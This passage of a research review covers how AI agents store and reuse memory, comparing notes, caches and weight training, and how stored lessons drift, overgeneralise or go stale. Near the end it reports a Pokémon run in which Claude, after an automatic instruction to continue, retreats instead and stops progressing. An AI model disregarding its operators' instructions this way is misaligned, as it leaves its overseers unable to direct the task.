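GLM wrote good notes, and by the end of the stream it had stored a rule in words for each of the 25 tasks. But prime-agent showed it only six notes at the start of each puzzle, and picked them without information about which puzzle was coming. In 154 cases, GLM met a rule it already had a note for, but the note appeared in only 40 of them. In those 40, it solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget. In the other 114, it used 23.7%, about as much as with no memory. The 40 weren't a random sample, so the note may not explain the whole difference,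 but failed retrieval clearly kept GLM from getting much of the value of its notes.

Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses, and each failed differently. In prime-agent, a note survives the session only if the agent marks it as global, and Luna never marked one in 600 sessions. In openclaw, a scheduled process is supposed to promote useful memories to a file that the agent reads in every session, but it never promoted any.

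The third harness, hermes-agent, loaded stored skills on 524 of 525 returns. Most of these skills contained general advice on how to approach a puzzle, which made no measurable difference to what the agent spent. But with the skills loaded, the agent ran code about two or three times per puzzle, compared with 8 to 15 times without them. The advice seems to have replaced some of the agent's own testing.

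At its lowest reasoning effort, Luna in hermes-agent also saved files about particular puzzles. It solved 52% of the 46 returns where it loaded something about the current puzzle, compared with 81% of the other returns. This may be because it wrote such files mainly for puzzles it found hard.

Lenton and colleagues then added a message after every puzzle, asking the agent to record anything that might help with the same task later. With Luna at high effort, this raised the share saved on the seen test to 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) in prime-agent. The effects in hermes-agent (0.18) and openclaw (0.07) could have been due to chance. In openclaw, Luna wrote dozens of notes but opened the one for the current task only once in 329 logged returns. With the full expert guidance, which also covers where to look, the share saved was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses.

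The model and the harnesses could therefore remember the puzzles, but they did not decide on their own to store a tested program for each rule and look for it when the rule came back. Anthropic concluded that its stronger models do better when they decide for themselves what to record. The two findings are compatible, because the instruction Anthropic found harmful stopped the model from recording its successes, whereas this guidance told the agent to keep them. But the guidance came from people who already knew that the same rules would return, and a developer may not know whether an agent's future tasks will repeat.

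### What notes did for unfamiliar puzzles

The same library of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling a region, can build every rule that the stream of seen puzzles draws from, and it covers at least some of the held-out puzzles. An agent that stored these operations as reusable parts could in principle have solved new puzzles with less work.

Lenton and colleagues told GLM to keep a file of small, general functions, build each program out of them, and move any reusable part of a successful program into the file. GLM ended up with 75 functions, and all 25 of its programs imported the file. But 21 of the programs consisted of a single call to a complete solution that GLM had stored there, and only one function was used in two different programs. On the held-out test, GLM showed no measurable savings (S = −0.04, interval −0.16 to 0.07).

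They then gave GLM a library of 131 ready-made functions from which the stream's rules are built. GLM used them in less than a tenth of its attempts and again saved no points. It spent most of its points on demonstrations to find out what the rule was, and the library couldn't replace those.

In one small exception, GLM saved 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) on the seen test and 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) on the held-out test when it went through the stream three times with its ordinary notes. The held-out saving is probably real, because the test was repeated many times, but it is less than a third of the saving from training Qwen's weights.

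Notes could also make an agent worse at new tasks. Across Luna's three harnesses and three levels of effort, no way of keeping notes significantly reduced spending on held-out tasks after correction for the number of comparisons, but a few significantly increased it. The largest increase was in hermes-agent at low effort. After Lenton and colleagues asked it to save notes liberally, it spent a quarter more on new puzzles than it did with an empty memory. The agent had saved only general advice and notes on old tasks, not prohibitions.

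Written memory may still help with unfamiliar puzzles. Lenton and colleagues attribute the poor results to these particular agents, which kept whole solutions or vague advice and nothing in between. They cite earlier work, ArcMemo, in which a memory of concepts drawn from solved puzzles raised a language model's score.

### Notes against weights

Lenton and colleagues used GLM to teach Qwen both through notes and through weight training, because comparing the two methods would mean little if one had a better teacher.

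GLM produced the notes by playing the whole stream with expert guidance, and it left its files for Qwen, which also had the guidance. The weights were trained with DAgger, an imitation method. Qwen plays, GLM gives its own reply in each situation Qwen reaches, and Qwen's adapter learns to produce that reply. Qwen therefore also learns how to recover from its own mistakes. Copying GLM's games would have been simpler, but they would have shown Qwen only positions that a good player reaches.

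Qwen might have failed to use GLM's notes because it didn't find them. Lenton and colleagues ran two more versions that put the material directly into Qwen's prompt. The first used a letter in which GLM wrote whatever it thought would help most, and the second used all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens.

| What Qwen received from GLM | S (seen test) | S (held-out test) |
|---|---|---|
| Files it had to find in the harness | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) |
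| A letter of advice in the prompt | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) | −0.05 (−0.10 to −0.01) |
| All 71 files in the prompt | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Training on GLM's replies | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

Qwen did about as well on familiar puzzles with all the files in view as it did after training. The two methods differed only on new puzzles. Xu, Dai and Zhang predicted this pattern when they argued that notes are a memo and not true memory, and it is some of the best evidence so far for their claim.

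Still, the figure of 0.29 overstates how much Qwen learned about solving puzzles, because part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, prime-agent. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 held-out puzzles in the harness and 31 in a plain loop without it. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 in the harness, so it had also become better at the puzzles. On the held-out test, untrained Qwen used 74.1% of the budget in the plain loop and trained Qwen used 60.4% in the harness, a saving of about 0.18.

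Some of the rest could have come from a single page of playing rules, which GLM was given before it replied. When Lenton and colleagues put that page in the untrained model's prompt and gave it no memory of the stream, it saved 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) on the held-out test, about a third of what training achieved. The untrained model often guessed before it had seen any demonstrations, and the page greatly reduced this.

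Training also used roughly 240 times as much text as the 71 files contained, with 21.3 million tokens from 21,047 of GLM's replies. It took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, including GLM's replies. The replies contained GLM's reasoning about what to do next, while the files contained mainly programs and demonstrations. The weights may have generalized better because Qwen learned from a far larger record of how to think about a puzzle, and not only because the result was stored in weights instead of files.

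Most deployed agents also have no stronger model to imitate. GLM solved more than 90% of the held-out puzzles, so Qwen had much to gain from imitating it. Lenton and colleagues tried two other ways of training Qwen. In one, it learned by reinforcement learning from the games it won, but it won few and soon stopped improving. In the other, it was supposed to learn from its own replies after seeing GLM's move, but it often mistook that move for one already made and ended up worse than when it started. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a general skill from a better solver through weight updates over a fairly short stream of tasks, but not that an agent can learn one from its own experience.

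More variety in the training made the skill more general. Lenton and colleagues also trained one adapter on several users' streams at once, each with its own 25 rules. With two users, the share saved on the held-out test rose to 0.40 (0.34 to 0.47). Four users gave no further gain at first, but when they trained the model again on all the data, without the frequent stops of the original procedure, the share reached 0.46 (0.40 to 0.53). An agent that serves many people may therefore learn more from their combined work than from any one person's, although pooling users' data raises privacy questions that don't arise with abstract puzzles.

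#### How far the results reach

The main models are small, and Qwen trained on only one stream for the central result. The intervals measure variation between puzzles, not between repeated training runs. GLM's results are better supported because Lenton and colleagues repeated them on eight other versions of the stream. The methods ranked much the same each time, with stored programs ahead of the demonstration cache and the cache ahead of ordinary notes.

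They also tested a different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a harder set of puzzles. Its program library saved 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) on the seen test and nothing on the held-out test, and its ordinary notes saved nothing on either. They didn't train any weights on these puzzles.

Stronger models may need less guidance, and results could differ with another pairing of model and harness. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Hermes) and finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory.

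### Benchmarks built on realistic work

Grid puzzles are useful because they are unlike anyone's job, but this also makes them a poor guide to how well agents would do real jobs. *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses six more realistic domains: software engineering, signal processing, disease forecasting, database queries, strategic games and sales forecasting. Every task has hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on the task.

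In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. An agent that works out the price format early and remembers it should need fewer queries for later questions. The database changes halfway through, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

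CL-Bench also compares each agent with a version of itself that starts every question afresh. The normalized gain is

g = (r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>),

where r<sub>1</sub> is the average score with experience, r<sub>0</sub> the average score without it, and r<sub>max</sub> the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

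The best system in the comparison gained about that much, 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no dedicated memory system, only the full history of its work in its context. The same model with a notepad that it rewrote as it went gained 18.2%. ACE, the playbook method whose failure lessons distracted Ji and colleagues' shopping agent, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system.

The result suggests that agents lose useful information when they turn experience into notes. This fits the puzzle experiments, where a cache of raw demonstrations beat the notes that agents wrote for themselves. But agents may still need notes, because a full history works only while it fits in the context, and agents in use for months will outgrow it. When Lenton and colleagues let their three harnesses run the whole puzzle stream as one conversation, two of them got worse as the conversation grew, mostly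 because the harness kept compressing it.

The notepad result also shows a weakness of measures like g and L, which can make an agent that plays badly with an empty memory look like a fast learner. Asawa and colleagues report a second score, on which 0 is GPT-5.4 without experience and 100% is the maximum. The notepad agent scored only 3.5%, while the agent with the full history scored 22.3%. The notepad agent had improved a good deal on its own baseline, but that baseline was probably low. A gain therefore means little without the absolute score.

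Even the best agents achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues found that agents relied too much on their latest observations and failed to reuse older ones. They also often held on to early mistakes after feedback had revealed them, as we would expect if an agent treats its first explanation as a rule.

#### Claude models on the same benchmark

Anthropic's study of agent memory also used CL-Bench's database questions, with newer Claude models. The notes Opus 5 wrote there paired rules with the reasons for believing them, which is close to what Lenton and colleagues had to spell out in their guidance.

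Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the main difficulty as deciding what to remember before knowing what comes next. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the value of memory depended on both the model and its instructions, and unverified guesses in the notes hindered later work. Lorica highlights another result, in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files while a newer one kept only 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and tested rules, and left out information it could already see.

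These results suggest that better models write better notes. They don't show that the notes make a model better at unfamiliar work, because every new question in the database task is about the same database. Learning how that database formats prices helps an agent with later questions about it, but teaches the agent nothing about other databases.

#### Other ways of building a stream

Several other benchmarks vary the relation between old and new tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL as a set of controlled task streams in coding, research and language reasoning. They test both memory and the ability to combine what the agent has learned on different tasks. AgentCL measures generalization separately from retention of old tasks. But according to Lenton and colleagues, it repeats the stream with the same instances, so an agent could do well the second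 time just by saving its answers.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* uses machine-learning research projects in which an agent proposes models, runs experiments and picks a final solution. It separately measures how earlier projects affect the agent's starting point, its exploration and its final result. These measurements could show the kind of narrowing that March described. An agent's notes might give it a better starting point on each project, but it might then explore less and end with no better a result.

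*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is much larger, with nearly 24,000 input files, 19 simulated applications and over 16,000 grading criteria written by people. In its main version, an agent must pass each level before it can try the next. It too finds that current harnesses have trouble learning continually.

### How new a new task is

Continual-ARC's finding that notes barely help with new tasks seems to contradict several earlier results. For example, notes raised Allard and colleagues' agent from 48% to 59% on new phone tasks. *CLIN* (2023) reported a similar gain with an agent whose weights never changed. The agent worked in ScienceWorld, a text simulation with tasks such as growing a plant, and kept a written memory that it updated after each attempt. On new types of task, the memory raised its first-attempt score by 13 points, and further updates added another 7.

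The difference probably comes from what the old and new tasks share. A new task in ScienceWorld takes place in the same kind of world. Allard and colleagues' new tasks used the same apps as the old ones, so a note about how the email tool works is just as useful for a new request. Two grid puzzles with different rules share only abstract operations, so a useful note would have to explain how to find a rule rather than state the rule for one puzzle.

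"New task" can therefore mean a new question about a familiar database, a new job with familiar tools, or a problem with an unfamiliar rule. Notes help with the first two, but there is little evidence that they help with the third. Much of an employee's value on a new project comes from knowing the company's systems and customers, so an agent that learned only such things would still become more competent at its job, though it wouldn't solve problems any better in a different one.

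### Training a model to use its notes

Notes and weight updates can also work together. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from the AI memory company Engram, describes giving a model a fixed set of good notes and then training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The notes stay as text, and the model learns which ones to read and when to check them against the original sources. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three workspaces, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes.

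This training addresses one of the failures in the puzzle experiments, where agents had useful notes and didn't open them. Engram also reports that the gains persisted when the notes changed, which suggests that the models had learned how to use notes and hadn't just memorized them. But the workspace was still familiar, so a harder check would be to compare two versions of the model on Continual-ARC's held-out test, one trained to use notes and one trained without them.

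Training on one task after another can also make a model lose old skills as it gains new ones. Lenton and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed examples, though the forgetting was still severe over a long sequence of tasks. Their own trained model showed no measurable forgetting, probably because each round of training drew on every earlier game. An agent that has to delete its users' data after each job couldn't be trained that way.

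## How stored lessons go wrong over time

A note that was right when an agent wrote it can become wrong because the agent has reworded it many times or because the thing it describes has changed. A note can also be wrong from the start if the agent based it on an unlucky result. Several experiments follow an agent's memory through these changes, but few separate prohibitions from other notes, so there is little direct evidence on whether prohibitions are harder to correct.

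### Rewriting correct lessons until they fail

In many memory systems, the agent revises its notes after every task, merging new lessons into old ones and deleting what looks redundant. Researchers call this consolidation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consolidation does harm even when the experience behind the notes is sound.

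The paper's clearest test used 19 grid puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 solved without memory. The model worked through the same puzzles repeatedly, and after each one it updated its notes with the correct solution in view. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). The abstract says the model failed 54% of the puzzles, but in the results 54% is the share it still solved, so it failed about 46%.

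Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved exaggerates any later decline, because some of those successes were lucky. A control largely resolves this concern, because the model still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds when it updated its notes from all 19 puzzles at once instead of one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles. Without notes, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once across the ten runs, but averaged only 58.5% per run. With notes, it averaged 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, since the agent had notes in both cases.

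Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. In ScienceWorld, scores rose for about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, the success rate was 64% with a memory built from 8 examples and 20% with one built from 128, the same as with no memory.

Stronger agents had the same problem, even with full control over their notes. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes over 400 steps of a longer stream of puzzles.

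| Model | No memory | Highest score on the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring a decline from the highest point in a noisy series exaggerates it, so comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Sonnet 5 did better after 400 steps than without memory, GLM 5.2 did equally well, and the other two did worse. The average fell from 42% without memory to 39% after 400 steps.

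### Three ways a rewrite spoils a lesson

Zhang and colleagues built their puzzles so they could trace the source of each error. Every puzzle has a rule for picking out objects in the grid, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and an operation to perform on them, such as recoloring. There are six kinds of puzzle, one for each picking rule.

One fault is that the agent merges lessons from puzzles that need different rules. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the study, gives an example. In a note about puzzles with a frame, GPT-5.4 wrote to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its color. Matching shapes and copying colors belong to two other kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle needs both. When the agent could choose what to keep, it ended up with clean examples of all six kinds, but only after 568 examples.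 An agent that must merge its notes after every eight examples has to group them long before that.

Lessons can also become overgeneral by losing the condition that made them true. A note from ScienceWorld recommends a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, which is good advice for melting but not for freezing. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, one agent merged its notes across all the tasks so far, while another kept notes only on the current task. The merging agent accumulated overgeneral notes about five times as fast, as judged by a language model, and finished 203 points behind.

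This fault should be especially damaging to prohibitions. If a rewrite shortens "never request more than 1,000 rows from the export service" to "never request more than 1,000 rows", the agent will limit its requests to every service. But Zhang and colleagues did not count how many prohibitions lost their conditions, and most of the faulty notes they describe recommend actions rather than forbid them. One note in a WebShop memory kept the agent clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and the agent did better after the researchers removed the note.

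The third fault is overfitting. After an agent had taken notes on many puzzles of one kind, it could still solve those exact puzzles but failed on slight variations. The example on Zhang's page, though, seems to show a note becoming vaguer rather than narrower. The early note was an instruction to compute a measure such as maximum size. Fifty rounds later, it was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

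Zhang explains the drift by the way updates are made. Each one is newly generated text, based partly on earlier generated text. Specific details, such as which color or which attribute, are the hardest to predict and so the most likely to disappear. This explanation fits the control with 19 puzzles, where the agent could see all the solutions at every update and restore any detail it had lost.

### Adding notes instead of rewriting them

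To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could do with its notes.

| What the agent could do after each puzzle | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
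| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, hiding the old notes while the agent wrote new ones helped more than forbidding rewriting, although they call rewriting the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points that separate the worst version from the best, and hiding the old notes recovered another 20. An agent that reads its old notes first may carry their mistakes into the new ones. Letting the agent delete notes also helped, presumably because it otherwise never gets rid of the bad ones.

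When the agent could choose between keeping raw examples and writing lessons, it mostly kept examples. It did about as well when it couldn't write lessons. When it could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory.

The case for raw records is weaker on more realistic tasks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with the playbook that ACE built and at most 70% with any selection of raw records. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini did better with raw records, completing 90% of tasks when given all of them and at most 85% with any kind of rewritten notes. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to compress their experience, but they recommend keeping the records as evidence and writing lessons only occasionally.

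### When a lesson shapes its own evidence

An agent that keeps its records can't always use them to recover from a bad lesson. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that the export service is broken and forbid itself to use it. It would then copy rows by hand, which is slow but works. After a month, its records would contain dozens of successes by hand and none with the export service. If someone then deleted the prohibition and asked the agent to draw fresh lessons from its records, it would probably conclude that copying by hand is the right method.

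*More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this "error reproduction". A mistaken strategy note can reproduce itself just as a mistaken prohibition can, but a prohibition also stops the agent from trying the forbidden method and getting new evidence about it, as in the hot stove effect.

The evidence that this happens in practice is only correlational. The researchers flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, they flagged new lessons more often if the agent had written them from records made while a flagged lesson was in view. The largest gap in flagging rates was 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, where it would have done badly without them.

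#### Writing guidance afresh for each task

The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps every trajectory and its outcome but discards all lessons after one use. Before a new task, the agent either reads the records of similar tasks directly or has the model turn them into one of three kinds of guidance: patterns of action that worked, an overall plan, or avoidance rules drawn from failures. It picks the option with the highest value of

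U = r + c√(ln N / n),

where r is the option's average result on similar past tasks (less a small charge for the extra call to the model), N is the number of those tasks, n is how many of them used the option, and c is 0.5. The second term favors options that the agent has rarely tried. With ten similar tasks, an option that averaged 0.65 over two uses scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, while one that averaged 0.10 over four uses scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48.

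This formula keeps one bad result from permanently ruling out a kind of guidance. It doesn't do the same for actions within the task, so it won't lead an agent that has stopped using the export service to try the service again.

The tests covered three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. On average, the agent completed 59.9% of new tasks with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% when it read its stored records directly, 49.0% when it stored only lessons, and 49.3% when it stored both records and lessons. With no memory it completed about 41%, so even stored lessons helped on average, despite the paper's title.

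A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent stored or discarded its guidance. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, slightly less than with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7% on the same tasks.

Avoidance rules were never the best kind of guidance. When Qwen3-Coder-Next had to use one kind of guidance throughout, plans worked best on ALFWorld and patterns of action worked best on WebShop. When agents could choose, they picked avoidance rules for 14% to 29% of tasks, but built-in exploration alone would have led them to pick these rules for about 9% of tasks, regardless of how well the rules worked.

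These rules were also better than bare prohibitions, because the prompt called for a reason and, where helpful, an alternative. One example in the paper is a rule against heating an object the agent isn't holding. The agent discarded every rule after one task, so the study can't show whether stored avoidance rules go wrong faster than stored plans.

Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. In a smaller WebShop test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson, which raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent with only lessons. But when the researchers permanently gave the approved lessons to an agent with Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approved lessons can evidently still do harm, perhaps because the agent sees them on tasks where they don't apply.

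### Lessons from bad luck

The organizational research on superstitious learning suggests that agents will also draw lessons from chance outcomes. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented jobs, such as exporting data, that an agent could do with either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

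In each test, a scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether it succeeded. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. In control tests, it read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a run with the opposite outcome.

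After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read either control note. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki also subtracted the corresponding rates after a success, which gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. If the tools succeed 87% and 60% of the time, that means about three extra failures in every 100 runs that follow a chance failure.

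The effect fell from 18.1 points to 4.2 when the log included a note that failures were independent of one another. Some of the choices made without that note may have been reasonable, since a tool that has just failed might still be down.

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Under the first, the model had to judge whether the decision had been sound given the information the agent had at the time. The second used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to answer that no change was needed. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with a clear effect and for all 11 tested.

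| Model | Standard lesson | Told to judge the decision | Neutral wording | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

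With the standard lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool. Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Both changes helped on average, but neither measurably helped Mistral Large 4. The changes might also keep an agent from learning when a tool really has broken, which the experiment didn't test.

When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the resulting lesson had almost no effect. Models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Lessons from failure may be more prone to error than lessons from success. The difference could also come from the prompt, because ReasoningBank's instructions are to explain why a run failed and how to prevent the failure, which presupposes that something was wrong with the decision.

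Most of the misleading lessons that Nakayashiki prints are advice to switch tools if one fails during a run, and none are bans on the better tool. The advice is sensible, but this strategy note did harm when the next session applied it to its first choice in a new run, before any tool had failed.

A reason may also make a bad note more persuasive. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored a planted note that told them to use the worse tool and gave no reason, yet both followed some of the misleading lessons, which did give reasons. An agent can use a stated reason to check a note, but it may follow the note without checking.

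### Prose notes and rules that run

Testing a rule against past experience checks it more reliably than rereading it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) followed agents through 25 games that come without instructions. The agents have to discover what each action does and how to win, and a method that clears one level may fail on the next.

Their first agent kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited. The agent never confirmed this guess, which may have been right, but filed it under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on.

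Later agents kept most of their knowledge as Python scripts, and the harness logged every action and the screen that followed. An agent can run a script that models the game against this log and see where its predictions are wrong. One run with Claude Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels. The prose agent was an earlier design, not a controlled comparison, so this score doesn't show how much the scripts contributed.

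The later agents kept some prose notes as well as scripts, so the two can be compared within the same runs. Of 2,319 scripts from levels they went on to clear, the agents rewrote 523 and abandoned 1,726. But they never removed a claim from their notes, only added corrections below it. In one game, the notes describe the player as two cells wide, then correct this to one cell, then return to two, and none of these entries is marked as withdrawn. The agent coped because it could check the log to see which width was right.

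Knowledge that the agents stored in code still went out of date. One game reverses its horizontal controls at certain levels, and in all three runs with Opus 5 the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. Checking the code against the old log couldn't reveal the error, because the direction had been right when the harness recorded it. In one run, the agent corrected the value in its script, carried the correction into the next level and was wrong again. In the other two, the agent made the direction a setting that it had to supply each time, and at the next change it found the right one within a few actions. These two agents had learned that the direction could change, which is more useful than knowing the current direction.

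Checking against the log would be less useful for a prohibition written as code, because once the agent stops trying an action, the log records no new attempts at it.

### When the facts change

An agent with outdated notes can do worse than an agent with no notes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stream of tasks in which the tool that works changes partway through. While the old tool was failing, an agent that kept every note succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The agent with notes kept returning to the old tool because it relied on what it had stored.

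TEPA, their own system, succeeded 95.0% of the time. It files each note under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the later results that support the note (s) and contradict it (f). It estimates the chance that the note still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

and withdraws the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow, since a note with ten supporting results would need 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note when its recent success rate drops below 34%, once it has at least three results. If it looks only at the last three, two failures are enough. The agent no longer sees a withdrawn note, but the system archives it so that people can audit it or the agent can use it again if the facts change back.

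In these tests, a fixed program chose the actions. A language model might have noticed that the old tool kept failing. When a language model answered questions about updated facts, it got 89.0% right using TEPA and 58.3% when it kept every note. Overwriting the old fact with the new one worked as well as TEPA. In another simulation, where users' preferences changed, a version of TEPA that tested notes before adopting them did no better overall than an agent with no memory, though an agent that kept every note did far worse.

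The outdated notes in the tool experiment were recommendations, so the agent tested each one whenever it followed it. Under the same rules, an outdated prohibition would stay in force until the agent broke it or learned of the change from another source.

The closest study of outdated prohibitions is *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026). It gave models a memory that stated a constraint and linked to its source record, but a newer record had withdrawn the constraint. The models could check only a limited number of links, and they often relied on the constraint without checking it. Decisions became accurate again once rules set which memories to check first. Neither this study nor the other experiments on changing memory appear to compare outdated constraints with outdated recommendations, so nobody seems to have measured whether prohibitions are harder to correct.

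The theory suggests that mistaken prohibitions take longer to correct than mistaken recommendations, and TEPA's thresholds give a rough idea of how large the difference could be. An agent needs three results to withdraw a note. It can collect them in three tasks if it uses a recommended tool every time, but it needs about 60 tasks if it tests a forbidden tool on one task in 20.

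## Reports from agents in long-running use

Most of the experiments so far used short tasks that researchers chose. Agents in everyday use work for weeks or months on whatever their users need, and much of the evidence about them comes from case reports. A case report can show that something happens and, if the logs are good, how it happened step by step. It can't show how often it happens, because people rarely write about an agent when nothing unusual occurred. It usually can't show the cause either, because nobody ran the same agent on the same work without its notes.

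### Two games of Pokémon

Anthropic's study of agent memory included long runs of *Pokémon Red*, in which the player explores a map, catches and trains creatures, and earns badges for beating the strongest opponents. Each model had a folder for notes. 机器之心 describes the two folders Lorica contrasted, as they stood after about 10,000 steps.

Sonnet 3.7, the older model, had spread its 413 files over 225 folders and earned one badge. It made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

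Fable 5 had four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus one top-level file. It saved plans, tested rules and routes, but not facts shown on the screen, such as its money and position. The top-level file held its current goal and its own rules for using the folder.

Even some of these notes weren't well founded. After seven failed throws at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it at once. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. The timing may have mattered, but chance plays a large part in catching Pokémon, so this could be the superstitious learning that Levitt and March described.

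The number of badges each model won is weak evidence of how useful its notes were. Fable 5 is a much newer model and probably plans better and reads the screen better, so it might have won more badges even without notes. A fairer test would swap the models' note folders and have both continue from the same point in the game. The runs do show that an agent can be overwhelmed by notes that contain no prohibitions, since Sonnet 3.7 struggled because it had accumulated many facts that were no longer true.

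### A wrong note about a mountain

In another part of the game, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. The player can jump down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that the building was east of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it therefore recorded that it had finished with Mt. Moon. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west and kept the wrong note.

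Anthropic then ran consolidation on this folder. Claude compared its notes with the record of its sessions, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went back to the mountain and reached the next city. In the run with the uncorrected note, Claude retreated to the earlier road three times and wrote that it should stop instead of looping again. It received an automatic reply with an instruction to go on, but retreated to the previous town and never reached the next city.

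The wrong note was a statement of fact, but it worked like a prohibition because it kept the agent away from the cave it still had to cross. Consolidation helped here, although it often made good notes worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Claude checked the note against the full record, which contained the answer. But 机器之心 describes only one run with the correction and one without, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

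### Developers who write down every mistake

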